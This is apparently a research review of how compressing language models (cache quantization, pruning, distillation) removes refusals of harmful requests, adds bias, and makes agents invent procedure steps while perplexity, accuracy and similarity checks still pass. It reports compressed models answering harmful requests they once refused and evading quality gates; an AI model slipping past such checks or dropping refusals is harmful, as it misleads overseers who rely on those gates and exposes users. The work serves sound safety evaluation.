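The eleven models range from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues left the weights at 16 bits and rounded each key and value as the model produced it. For each token in each layer, their code found the smallest and largest numbers, divided the range between them into equally spaced levels (four for a 2-bit cache), and rounded every number to the nearest level.

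The 1,894 prompts come from five sets:

- 520 harmful requests from AdvBench
- 320 from HarmBench, a similar collection
- 450 from XSTest, of which 250 are safe questions that merely sound dangerous
- 541 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format
- 63 that the researchers wrote themselves

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, judged whether each reply was a refusal. Two people checked 200 replies without knowing which model had written them, and WildGuard agreed with their final labels on 94 percent. The perplexity measurements used WikiText-103, a larger version of WikiText-2.

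The main safety measure is *ConditionalFlip*, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance after compression:

ConditionalFlip = (prompts the original refuses and the compressed build answers) / (prompts the original refuses)

Mistral-7B originally refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. With a 4-bit cache it answered 50 of those, so its ConditionalFlip is 15.2 percent.

### Different models, different patterns

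The table gives AdvBench results for a selection of builds. The perplexity ratios follow from the perplexities that Xu and colleagues list.

| Model | Cache | Perplexity ratio | ConditionalFlip | Refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8-bit | 1.06 | 0.2% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 6,900 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 1.03 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
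| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | 1.10 | 10.6% | 72.7% → 72.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | 1.26 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 1.52 | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 335 | 91.8% | 99.0% → 8.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3-bit | 4.8 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2-bit | 254 | 58.1% | 93.1% → 40.6% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, quality and refusal collapse together. Its perplexity is 6.5 with a 16-bit cache, 1,803 at 6 bits and about 45,000 at 4 bits. (The paper's text gives the 6-bit result as "1,803×", but 1,803 is the perplexity; the ratio is about 277.) Its pass rate on IFEval also falls from 69.5 to 16.8 percent at 6 bits. The model would fail any quality gate long before 4 bits. Its safety labels are also hard to interpret by then, because WildGuard counted most replies to AdvBench as compliance but 97 percent of replies to XSTest's safe questions as refusals.

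Mistral-7B is the study's main example of a silent failure. At 4 bits, its perplexity rises by only 3 percent, from 5.22 to 5.37, yet it answers about one in seven of the harmful requests it used to refuse. This rate, called ConditionalFlip, is 20.2 percent on HarmBench but only 4.1 percent on the unsafe half of XSTest.

When LLaMA-3.1-8B's attention cache is compressed to 3 bits, its perplexity rises from 6.4 to 31.0, but only 1.7 percent of its refusals turn into compliance. A gate based on perplexity would correctly reject this build. The build still refuses almost everything it should, but it also refuses 30.4 percent of XSTest's safe questions, up from 7.6 percent.

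### Changes in the other direction

ConditionalFlip counts only changes from refusal to compliance. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero, and new refusals of harmful requests do not offset lost ones. The lack of offsetting matters most for Mistral-7B. Its refusal rate on AdvBench barely moved, from 63.1 to 61.9 percent, because its 4-bit build refused about 44 requests that the original had answered, which nearly offset the refusals it lost. Mixtral-8x7B lost about 40 refusals at 4 bits and gained as many, so its rate did not change.

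Xu and colleagues are right that Mistral-7B "loses 15.2% of its refusals", but the 4-bit build is only slightly more willing overall to help with harmful requests, so it is not a case of hidden danger. The flips still matter to a team that has checked the original's refusals on particular requests, because it can no longer rely on those results. Some flips occur even under very mild compression. Mistral-7B's 8-bit cache flips 2.7 percent with unchanged perplexity, and *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that an 8-bit build changed several percent of safety labels.

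A low ConditionalFlip can also hide damage, because the judging rules count garbled text as a refusal. When Xu and colleagues compressed only the keys in LLaMA-3.1-8B's cache to 3 bits, 18 refusals flipped. When they compressed the values as well, only 8 did. On the 16 prompts that flipped only with the keys compressed, replies averaged 1,137 characters in that setting and 76 with both compressed. The short replies were also much less predictable under the original model. The researchers conclude that the extra damage made the replies incoherent, not safer.

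### What a perplexity gate would have caught

Xu and colleagues list AdvBench results for 44 compressed builds: eleven models, each with an 8-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit cache. A gate that allows perplexity to rise by 5 percent would divide them as follows:

| | Refusal rate fell by 10 or more points | Fell by less, or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 0 | 15 |
| Gate rejects | 16 | 13 |

The gate catches all sixteen large losses. By the ConditionalFlip measure, twenty builds lost at least 10 percent of their original refusals, and the gate misses only one, Mistral-7B at 4 bits. A 2 percent limit would have rejected that build too, although the paper's perplexity graph shows it in a "safe" zone below 2 percent. The figures also contradict the paper's claim that perplexity stays near its original level in most models after refusal collapses.

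Perplexity did much better here than BERTScore did in Kadadekar's builds, but the test was easier. Eleven of the sixteen losses come from 2-bit caches, where perplexity rose about tenfold or more. Moderate rises in perplexity predict little about refusal. Yi-1.5-9B lost 17 points of refusal when its perplexity rose by 26 percent, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost less than one point when its perplexity more than tripled. No single perplexity limit would separate safe builds from unsafe ones across these models. The limit worked in this test because it was so strict that it also rejected nearly half of the builds that had kept their refusals.

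### FP8 in serving software

The results so far come from simulated compression, in which the code rounds each number and converts it back to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also ran 100 AdvBench prompts through Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with a real 8-bit cache.

vLLM's 8-bit formats are floating-point, or FP8. They work like scientific notation: some bits set the scale of a number and the rest record its digits. The e4m3 format has three bits for digits, while e5m2 has two and covers a wider range. According to *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* (2026), e4m3 is the preferred format because it preserves accuracy better.

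| Cache format | Refusal rate | ConditionalFlip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | – | – |
| FP8 e4m3 | 93% | 7.1% | 3.5–13.9% |
| FP8 e5m2 | 69% | 30.3% | 22.1–40.0% |

The e5m2 loss is large and, unlike Mistral-7B's, almost entirely in one direction. A setting available in ordinary serving software can therefore remove many refusals. Xu and colleagues describe the loss in their conference abstract as about 150 times worse than with simulated 8-bit rounding, but that ratio depends on a single flip among 515 refusals in the simulation.

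The experiment does not show that a quality gate would have missed the problem, because the published results give no perplexity for either FP8 build. The researchers tested only Qwen-2.5-7B this way, and it is the most fragile model in the study. Calibration may also matter. vLLM divides numbers by a scale before storing them in FP8, and it sets that scale to 1.0 unless the operator asks for calibration. vLLM's developers recommend estimating the scales from a suitable dataset. Xu and colleagues describe their settings only as standard, so it is unclear whether they calibrated the scales.

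### Why refusal might fail before perplexity

Xu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how much of a model's internal activity each behaviour depends on. Each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Perplexity reflects the whole list, since predicting ordinary text draws on many kinds of information. Refusal depends mainly on a few directions within it, such as the refusal direction that Banterhearts examined. Rounding adds a small error throughout the list, which could overwhelm a weak signal in those few directions even if it is too small to affect perplexity.

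The argument uses the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which divides the energy of a signal by the energy of the error. Energy here means the sum of the squared numbers. If rounding adds the same average error in every direction, then

SNR in the refusal directions = α × SNR in the whole representation

where α is the average energy per refusal direction divided by the average energy per direction overall.

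Suppose the average direction has energy 1 and rounding adds error with energy 0.01 to every direction. The overall signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then 100. If α is 0.01, each refusal direction has energy 0.01, the same as the error, so its SNR is 1. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step and quadruples the error's energy, so a hundredfold difference in SNR corresponds to about 3.3 bits. The refusal signal in an 8-bit cache would be about as noisy as the whole representation in a cache of just under 5 bits.

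The algebra is sound, but it shows only what would happen if α were small. The proof also shows that having few refusal directions is not enough, since a strong signal in a few directions would survive rounding better than average. Xu and colleagues did not measure α in any model. They chose values between 0.001 and 0.01 because these would explain a large gap between perplexity and refusal. If α were that small everywhere, refusal should usually fail several bits before perplexity deteriorates, unless refusal tolerates much more noise than text prediction. But in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B, perplexity deteriorated first.

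The researchers measured how strongly rounding errors pushed along the refusal direction in two models. The push was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large. This helps explain why Qwen lost its refusals along with much else. It does not explain the silent case, Mistral, because the push there was smaller.

The theory also addresses why some models fail suddenly. Gemma-2-9B's ConditionalFlip, for example, rises from 0.8 to 91.8 percent when its cache goes from 3 bits to 2. In the theory, each refused prompt lies some distance from the boundary between refusing and complying, and rounding pushes it at random. If most prompts are about equally far from the boundary, they start to cross it at about the same level of noise. But random pushes are as likely to move a prompt away from the boundary as towards it, so fewer than half of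 the refusals could flip this way. Rates of 80 to 98 percent require something that pushes most prompts towards the boundary, or a general breakdown of the model.

### Outlier channels and Per-Channel Reduction

Each position in a key or value is a *channel*. A few channels, called *outliers*, take much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the outliers determine the size of the steps between rounding levels.

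A 3-bit cache has eight levels, separated by seven steps. Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 70 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 7. With a shared scale, each step is 70/7 = 10, which is wider than the refusal channel's entire range, so nearly all its information is lost. If each channel has its own scale, the refusal channel's steps shrink to 1 and it can use all eight levels. The average squared error in that channel falls by 1 − (7/70)², or 99 percent. If the refusal channel's range were 63, close to the outlier's, the same change would reduce its error by only 19 percent.

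*Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR) tests which situation a model is in. The tester first compresses one layer at a time to find the *critical layer*, where compression flips the most refusals. The tester then compresses that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a scale for each channel:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)

In Mistral-7B's critical layer, separate scales reduced the flip rate from 34.2 to 7.9 percent, which gives a PCR of 77 percent. Xu and colleagues use PCR, together with the number of vulnerable layers, to distinguish three failure modes:

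- **Outlier-crushes-safety:** refusal depends on ordinary channels that lose precision because of the outliers. PCR is above 70 percent, and finer scales should help.
- **Outlier-as-safety:** refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. PCR is below 30 percent, and the critical layers need a 16-bit cache.
- **Multi-layer dilution:** refusal depends on many layers, so small losses accumulate and repairing one layer is not enough.

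No model in the study has a PCR below 50 percent on the main test, so the outlier-as-safety mode remains hypothetical. Xu and colleagues assign Qwen-2.5-7B to this mode when explaining one result, although its PCR is 54.5 percent. Their AdvBench results suggest the opposite, since compressing only the ordinary channels of the model's critical layer flipped 75 percent of refusals, while compressing only the outliers flipped 16 percent.

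The evidence is stronger that models differ in how many layers refusal depends on. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping only the first layer's cache at 16 bits reduced ConditionalFlip from 90.3 to 5.4 percent. In Mistral-7B, protecting the most critical layer reduced it only from 15.2 to 10.4 percent. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute this difference to post-training rather than architecture. The eleven models differ in both, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

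### How well the diagnostic predicted repairs

The researchers compared two repairs. One keeps the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits. The other, Group-64, gives every 64 channels their own scale. The table shows ConditionalFlip on AdvBench:

| Model | Cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Group-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
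| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The choice of repair matters, since the one that works for Qwen hardly helps Gemma. In eight of the nine models that received the full protocol, the chosen repair prevented 52 to 98 percent of the flips. The ninth, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had only four flips to prevent. Most repairs enlarged the compressed cache by 3 to 7 percent, but Phi-3.5-mini's enlarged it by 47 percent.

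Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right direction of repair for all nine models. A prediction counted as correct if separate scales also helped on new prompts. They helped in every model, so always guessing "yes" would have scored just as well. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen-2.5-7B both passed even though Group-64 prevented none of their flips during the check.

The choice of prompts can also change the prescription. Qwen's PCR is 54.5 percent on the full set of prompts but 70.6 percent on the 20 used for calibration. Under the published rules, a score above 70 percent with so few vulnerable layers calls for Group-64 alone, which leaves 88.2 percent of Qwen's refusals flipped. For Mistral-7B, the middle 90 percent of estimates from random sets of 20 prompts ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Xu and colleagues recommend adding prompts when the uncertainty range covers two prescriptions.

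The researchers derived the rules from the models in their study, so OLMo-2-7B, an outside model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a fairer test. They applied the protocol to it and found a PCR of 100 percent, which calls for Group-64. That repair reduced flips on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58 percent to zero. The usual 20 prompts produced no flips in the critical layer, so this result required all 63 prompts.

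PCR also poorly predicts how much a repair will help. KIVI, an existing compression method, gives each key channel its own scale. At 2 bits, it reduced Gemma-2-9B's ConditionalFlip from 91.8 to 2.9 percent, but DeepSeek-7B's only from 85 to 66 percent, even though DeepSeek-7B's PCR was 87.5 percent. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that separate scales become less effective under extreme compression.

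The full protocol takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and the repairs slow serving by less than 1 percent. But it requires more labelling than a refusal test. Scanning Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers with 63 prompts each produces 1,764 replies for a judge to label, more than three times as many as running AdvBench once on the compressed model. The protocol is more useful for choosing a repair after a refusal test has found a problem. A team would then also need to test the repaired model on safe requests, because ConditionalFlip cannot distinguish a model that correctly refuses harmful requests from one that refuses safe ones too.

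## Benchmark accuracy against safety, truthfulness and bias across compression methods

Many teams check a compressed model with multiple-choice tests such as ARC and MMLU, not with perplexity or scores for written answers. Before the studies above, Zhichao Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warned against trusting one kind of score in *Beyond Perplexity*. They found that compression could make a model's text less harmful while worsening its treatment of some social groups, and advised researchers always to report perplexity and safety together. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) followed that advice in *UNICOMP*, with a wider set of compression methods and more than 40 datasets.

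### Seventeen compressed models

Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 compressed builds, nine of LLaMA-3.1-8B and eight of Qwen-2.5-7B, made in three ways:

- **Pruning:** Wanda and SparseGPT each set half of the weights to zero, either anywhere in the model or in a fixed pattern of two in every four, which some hardware can process faster.
- **Quantization:** 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, plus SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits for both the weights and the numbers that the model computes as it runs.
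- **Distillation:** a smaller model learns to imitate the original. Nvidia's two Minitron models derive from LLaMA, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, and Low-Rank Clone derives from Qwen.

"Retained performance" expresses a compressed model's scores as a percentage of the original model's. Its four parts are knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, and multilingual and cultural ability. The knowledge part averages five tests, including MMLU and both ARC sets, so ARC makes up about a tenth of the total. The multilingual and cultural part includes BBQ, so a bias test counts towards performance.

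The researchers then ranked the 17 builds by performance and by each of six reliability scores, and computed the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a build's two ranks and n is the number of builds. For safety, the squared differences add up to 850, so ρ = 1 − 5,100/4,896, or −0.04. Fairness (+0.36) and privacy (+0.33) had no significant link with performance either, while truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked it closely, at 0.73 to 0.90. The published scores reproduce all of these figures except the one for fairness, which comes out at about −0.21.

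With 17 builds, a rank correlation must reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, and the three strong correlations easily exceed that. But the 95 percent intervals are roughly −0.5 to +0.45 for safety and −0.2 to +0.7 for privacy, so the data are compatible with anything from no link to a fairly useful one. The builds also come from only two original models, and several differ only in the pruning pattern, so they carry less information than 17 unrelated models would. The study is a reason not to assume a strong link between performance and safety, but it does not rule out a link.

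### What the safety score combines

The near-zero figure for safety also combines two opposite patterns. The safety score averages three tests: refusal of plainly harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and the handling of safe questions that sound dangerous. Performance has a correlation of about +0.83 with refusal of plainly harmful requests, which von Rad and colleagues call misuse refusal, and about −0.56 with jailbreak resistance.

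The negative figure for jailbreaks may partly reflect the models' incompetence, much as garbled replies counted as refusals in the attention-cache study. LLaMA pruned by Wanda in the two-in-four pattern solves only 4 percent of a set of school maths problems, down from 77 percent before pruning, yet its jailbreak score is higher than the original model's.

The jailbreak scores may also be unreliable, because the classifier's labels matched a human's on only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples. The classifier did poorly on replies in unusual formats, such as words spelled with digits. Von Rad and colleagues argue that this affects comparisons between builds less, because the same classifier labelled all the replies, but that holds only if compression doesn't change the format of the replies.

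Some of the scores also look more like copying errors than coincidences. Thirteen of the 19 jailbreak scores (the 19 include the two original models) match a score in the misuse column to the second decimal, although the two tests use different prompts. Three separate Qwen builds score exactly 35.00.

Which model stayed safer depends on whether the jailbreak scores are right. By the combined score, LLaMA's builds kept on average 95 percent of the original's safety but only 72 percent of its performance, while Qwen's kept 86 and 85 percent. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's safety is notably robust to compression and that Qwen holds up better on the other dimensions. On fairness, however, the two averages are nearly equal. On misuse refusal alone, Qwen's builds kept 93 percent and LLaMA's 79, which reverses the order on safety.

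One of the fairness score's three parts comes from a test of income predictions for people of different sexes and races. The published table marks lower values on this test as better, but the score's formula rewards higher ones. This part alone ranges from near zero to well above the original model's level, so it dominates the fairness score.

### ARC and MMLU as quality gates

The misuse results are more trustworthy, since the classifier agreed with the human on all 13 examples checked. They allow a direct test of a gate based on ARC. The table gives percentages for the two original models and five of the builds.

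| Build | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Misuse refusal | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 53.5 | 61.4 | 87.0 | 79.2 |
| LLaMA, GPTQ | 53.4 | 61.4 | 88.7 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, SmoothQuant | 52.8 | 58.8 | 87.3 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Depth | 45.7 | 60.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Width | 49.2 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen, original | 55.3 | 71.8 | 91.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, SmoothQuant | 55.6 | 71.1 | 89.6 | 72.6 |

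Misuse refusal fell by 10 or more points in five of the 17 builds. A gate that allows ARC-Challenge accuracy to fall by up to 2 points would reject all five. It would accept only the six quantized builds, where refusal fell by no more than about 3 points.

This success depends on the choice of benchmark and margin. Minitron-Depth lost 51 points of misuse refusal but only half a point on MMLU, so a 2-point gate based on MMLU would accept it. The ARC Challenge test has 1,172 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly 3 points. A team that allowed a 5-point fall on ARC to avoid false alarms would accept Minitron-Width, which also lost 51 points of misuse refusal.

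Both failures involve distillation. Minitron's smaller model was trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the larger one, and training on that scale can change behaviour far more than rounding the weights does. If those tokens contained few refusals, the training could have restored the model's factual knowledge but not its refusal behaviour.

The ARC gate fails for bias even with a threshold of 2 points. SmoothQuant left ARC accuracy within a point of the original in both models, yet BBQ accuracy fell by 22 points in LLaMA and 11 in Qwen. BBQ has more than 58,000 questions, so chance cannot explain such large drops. But some of its questions state the answer in the text, so weaker reading comprehension could account for part of the drops.

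### Why some dimensions track accuracy

Truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores may track performance because their tests partly measure the same abilities. Some safety benchmarks show the same overlap across unmodified models. Ordinary question-answering sets make up a quarter of the truthfulness score, and the worst LLaMA version, produced by 2:4 pruning with Wanda, lost most on these, with its average falling from 52 percent to 13 percent. Its score for checking claims against supplied evidence fell only from 67 percent to 50 percent.

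The robustness tests include classifying slightly altered text, which a model cannot do if it can no longer classify the original. The "awareness" part of the ethics score covers questions about the model's own abilities and about other people's emotions and perspectives. In LLaMA pruned by Wanda without a fixed pattern, awareness fell from 81 to 55 percent, while judgments of everyday moral situations improved slightly, from 63 to 68 percent. A high correlation with benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that accuracy can stand in for values or honesty, since it may only mean that the two tests overlap.

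Von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge survives compression much better than reasoning because of Goodhart's law. Developers judge compression methods by ARC and MMLU, so the field has in effect optimized for them. One experiment gives this some support. SparseGPT uses sample text to decide which weights to remove. When the researchers replaced its usual web text with maths and science questions, the pruned LLaMA's score on school maths rose from 37 to 55 percent. The choice of sample text therefore affects which abilities survive, but the experiment did not test whether selecting methods by ARC had made any model less safe.

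### Bias at five levels of precision

BBQ's ambiguous questions give a cleaner test of bias because they leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 of these questions at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and ran each question five times. They counted a new bias when a model never chose the stereotyped answer at 16 bits but chose it at least once at lower precision.

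Their abstract reports new biases on 6 to 21 percent of previously unbiased questions and says that perplexity does not reveal such changes. But the bias figures are for 3-bit models, while the small perplexity changes quoted beside them are for 8-bit and 4-bit models. The next table gives the rise in perplexity at each precision, followed by the share of previously unbiased questions that became biased.

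| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.05% / 0.1% | +0.4% / 0.3% | +4.0% / 2.2% | +27.5% / 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | +0.05% / 0.9% | +0.4% / 0.9% | +2.8% / 5.6% | +10.2% / 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.2% / 0.5% | +1.5% / 1.3% | +10.5% / 3.4% | +83.3% / 21.1% |

At 3 bits, perplexity rose by at least 10 percent in every model, so a check that allowed a rise of at most 5 percent would have rejected all three builds behind the headline result. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by less than 3 percent only in Mistral, although the abstract says it did so in all three models. Rath and Maliakkal describe a "173×" disparity for Mistral at 3 bits, but the two percentages they compare, 17.7 and 10.2, differ by a factor of only 1.7 and measure different things.

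The 4-bit results are better evidence against using perplexity to monitor safety. Qwen and Mistral would both pass the same perplexity check, although Mistral had become biased on about one in eighteen of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Mistral was also the model that failed silently in the attention-cache study.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 3-bit results. Across all the questions on which Phi was originally unbiased, it gave the stereotyped answer 19.5 percent of the time at 3 bits. Its responses changed on only 21.1 percent of those questions, so it must have chosen the stereotype in about nine out of ten runs on the questions where they changed.

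But the count includes changes in only one direction, like ConditionalFlip in the attention-cache study. Questions on which the models had leaned towards the stereotype moved the other way, and the overall share of stereotyped answers at 3 bits rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent. "Unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent. The remaining answers, which named the other person, rose from about 6 to 13 percent. The lost "unknown" answers therefore split almost evenly between stereotyped and non-stereotyped guesses. Rath and Maliakkal argue that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from their early training, but the figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the models became more willing to guess.

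*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), a larger study, compared 50 quantized builds with their ten originals on 13 bias datasets. Up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Where overall scores did change, they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others, which the averages did not show.

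### What refusal tests and BBQ leave out

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tests what a model writes when a prompt takes a stereotype for granted, which neither BBQ nor a refusal test records. Models are asked to continue articles that open with a stereotype, such as a complaint that parents of a certain religion neglect their children. The main measure is the *rebuttal* rate, the share of answers that challenge, correct or decline the stereotype. Ferrara compares the results with other safety tests, not with perplexity or ARC, so the study tests whether one kind of safety test can substitute for another.

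Ferrara used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Bonsai-27B, which its developer retrained from Qwen to work with 1-bit weights. Ferrara measured the average bits per weight from the files because a build's name can be inaccurate. The "3-bit" builds averaged 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight because they keep some components at higher precision.

Rebuttal rates stayed within 5 points of the original model's down to 4.0 bits, but fell much further in all four builds at 2.8 bits or below. The table shows changes in percentage points, and an *endorsement* is an answer that asserts the stereotype.

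| Build | Measured bits | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Other safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, IQ2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | none worse by 3 points |
| Qwen, IQ1_M | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | BBQ −20.0 |
| Gemma, IQ2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | refusals −5.7 and −3.1 on two tests |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | BBQ −7.7 |

The two Qwen builds just repeated the opening they were supposed to continue in 26 and 53 percent of answers. This is more a failure to write than a change in the views expressed, and anyone reading the output would notice it. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype much more often. Bonsai mostly stopped declining to continue such articles but still refused 98.8 percent of directly harmful requests. Gemma mostly stopped adding corrections, but its BBQ accuracy stayed near 100 percent.

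The result for Bonsai is firmer than the result for Gemma. The table uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. With Google's Gemini as a second judge, the changes in Bonsai were nearly the same, but Gemma's rebuttals fell by only 10 points and its endorsements rose by only 5. No build here was between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, where Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit builds probably belong, so the two studies cannot be used to confirm each other in that range.

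An earlier account of the work, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), warned more broadly that a model could pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased". It reported stereotypes in 24 to 27 percent of open-ended answers across the compression levels tested, but a rate that barely changes between levels is not evidence that compression raised it. The later results support the warning only for versions compressed to 2.8 bits or below, which is much heavier compression than the usual 4-bit formats.

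## Agents that invent steps after passing perplexity and accuracy checks

The stereotype tests showed that compression can change a model in ways a refusal test does not detect. In July 2026, Kennedy and Kennedy reported another such change in models used as *agents*, which carry out a task through a series of actions. Some of their lightly compressed models added invented steps to written procedures. In the clearest case, the model had passed checks on perplexity, accuracy and internal similarity.

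### Three acceptance checks

Kennedy and Kennedy start from three checks that a team might use to accept a compressed model:

- its perplexity ratio is no higher than 1.15
- its MMLU accuracy stays within the confidence interval
- its internal outputs stay similar to the original's when both models receive random inputs

The perplexity check is lenient because it allows a 15 percent rise, three times the 5 percent used to assess the attention-cache builds above. The MMLU check's strictness depends on how many questions the team uses. For a model that scores 60 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.8 points on the full test but 3 points on a sample of 1,000 questions.

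The similarity check is a distance metric. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes distance metrics, which measure how much a compressed model differs from the original, from capability metrics such as accuracy and perplexity. A distance metric can detect changes that cancel out in an accuracy score. If the check uses random inputs, the team also doesn't need to collect test questions or sample text.

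### Listing the steps of a procedure

In the safety test, the model receives a standard operating procedure (written instructions for a routine task) and has to list the steps. If a refund procedure's only steps are to find the order, check the date and issue the refund, a model that also lists "send the customer a voucher" has invented a step. Kennedy and Kennedy registered the test in advance, used enough queries to detect the effect they were looking for, and compared builds on the same queries.

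Each model was compressed in two ways, by low-rank compression and by magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The low-rank version of Mistral-7B had a perplexity ratio of 1.069 and invented 1.73 more steps per query than the original. A pruned version with matching perplexity invented none.

The contrast between the two methods also appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model, but there the perplexity check did better:

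| Model | Perplexity ratio of the low-rank build | Within the 1.15 limit? | Low-rank build invents steps? | Matched pruned build does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.069 | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen | 1.17 | no, narrowly | yes | no |
| Llama | above the limit | no | yes | no |

Kennedy and Kennedy write in their abstract that compressed models from three families passed every check and then invented steps. Under the stated limit, only the Mistral model did both. The Qwen model was just outside the limit, and the perplexity check caught the Llama failure. Kennedy and Kennedy add in the abstract that a model can evade the perplexity check only if the limit leaves room for low-rank compression.

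A 5 percent limit would have rejected the Mistral build too, but also the pruned build, which invented nothing. The two had the same perplexity, so no perplexity limit could have accepted one and rejected the other. This is the study's strongest evidence against perplexity as a monitor, and it holds in all three models.

Perplexity on a different text might have distinguished them. *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a multi-stage low-rank compression method. Leaving out one stage made no difference to perplexity on text like that used for compression, but worsened it by 24 points on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly news text.

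### What output similarity measures

The similarity check uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing the internal activity of two networks. Its simplest version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the two models' activations, with a row for each input, a column for each channel, and each channel's average subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations match, apart from rotation and overall scale.

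High-variance channels dominate CKA. If a layer has two unrelated channels with variances of 10 and 1, and compression deletes the weaker one, CKA is still 0.995. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a similar result in real networks, where researchers removed components of the internal activity and CKA still indicated high similarity when accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Conversely, Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed CKA substantially while barely changing the models' behaviour.

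A team can instead compare the two models' predictions on real text. Suppose the original gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Two common measures of the difference are

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q| = 0.20

KL divergence = Σ p · log(p/q) ≈ 0.09

where p is the original's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. The most likely token has also changed, which is called a flip. Testing 802 altered copies of 19 models, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the share of flipped tokens was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation.

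The number of flips does not show how they affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned builds of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning had lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, the pruning method in von Rad and colleagues' study, had raised it by 4.8 points.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain why a distance can fail to predict a score:

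new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

N is the number of questions, V is the number whose result changed between right and wrong, and f is the share of those changes that were improvements. If 80 results out of 1,000 change and half of the changes are improvements, the score stays the same. If only a quarter are improvements, it falls by 4 percentage points. KL divergence tracks V much better than it tracks f.

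In tests on 69 quantized builds of two models, with 24 and 35 billion parameters, a larger KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score across all builds of each model. The rank correlations were −0.72 and −0.86. Among builds that kept at least 99 percent of the original's score, which are the ones a team would normally choose between, the correlations were only −0.07 and −0.23, and neither was statistically significant. Those groups had 18 and 22 builds, so a modest relationship is still possible.

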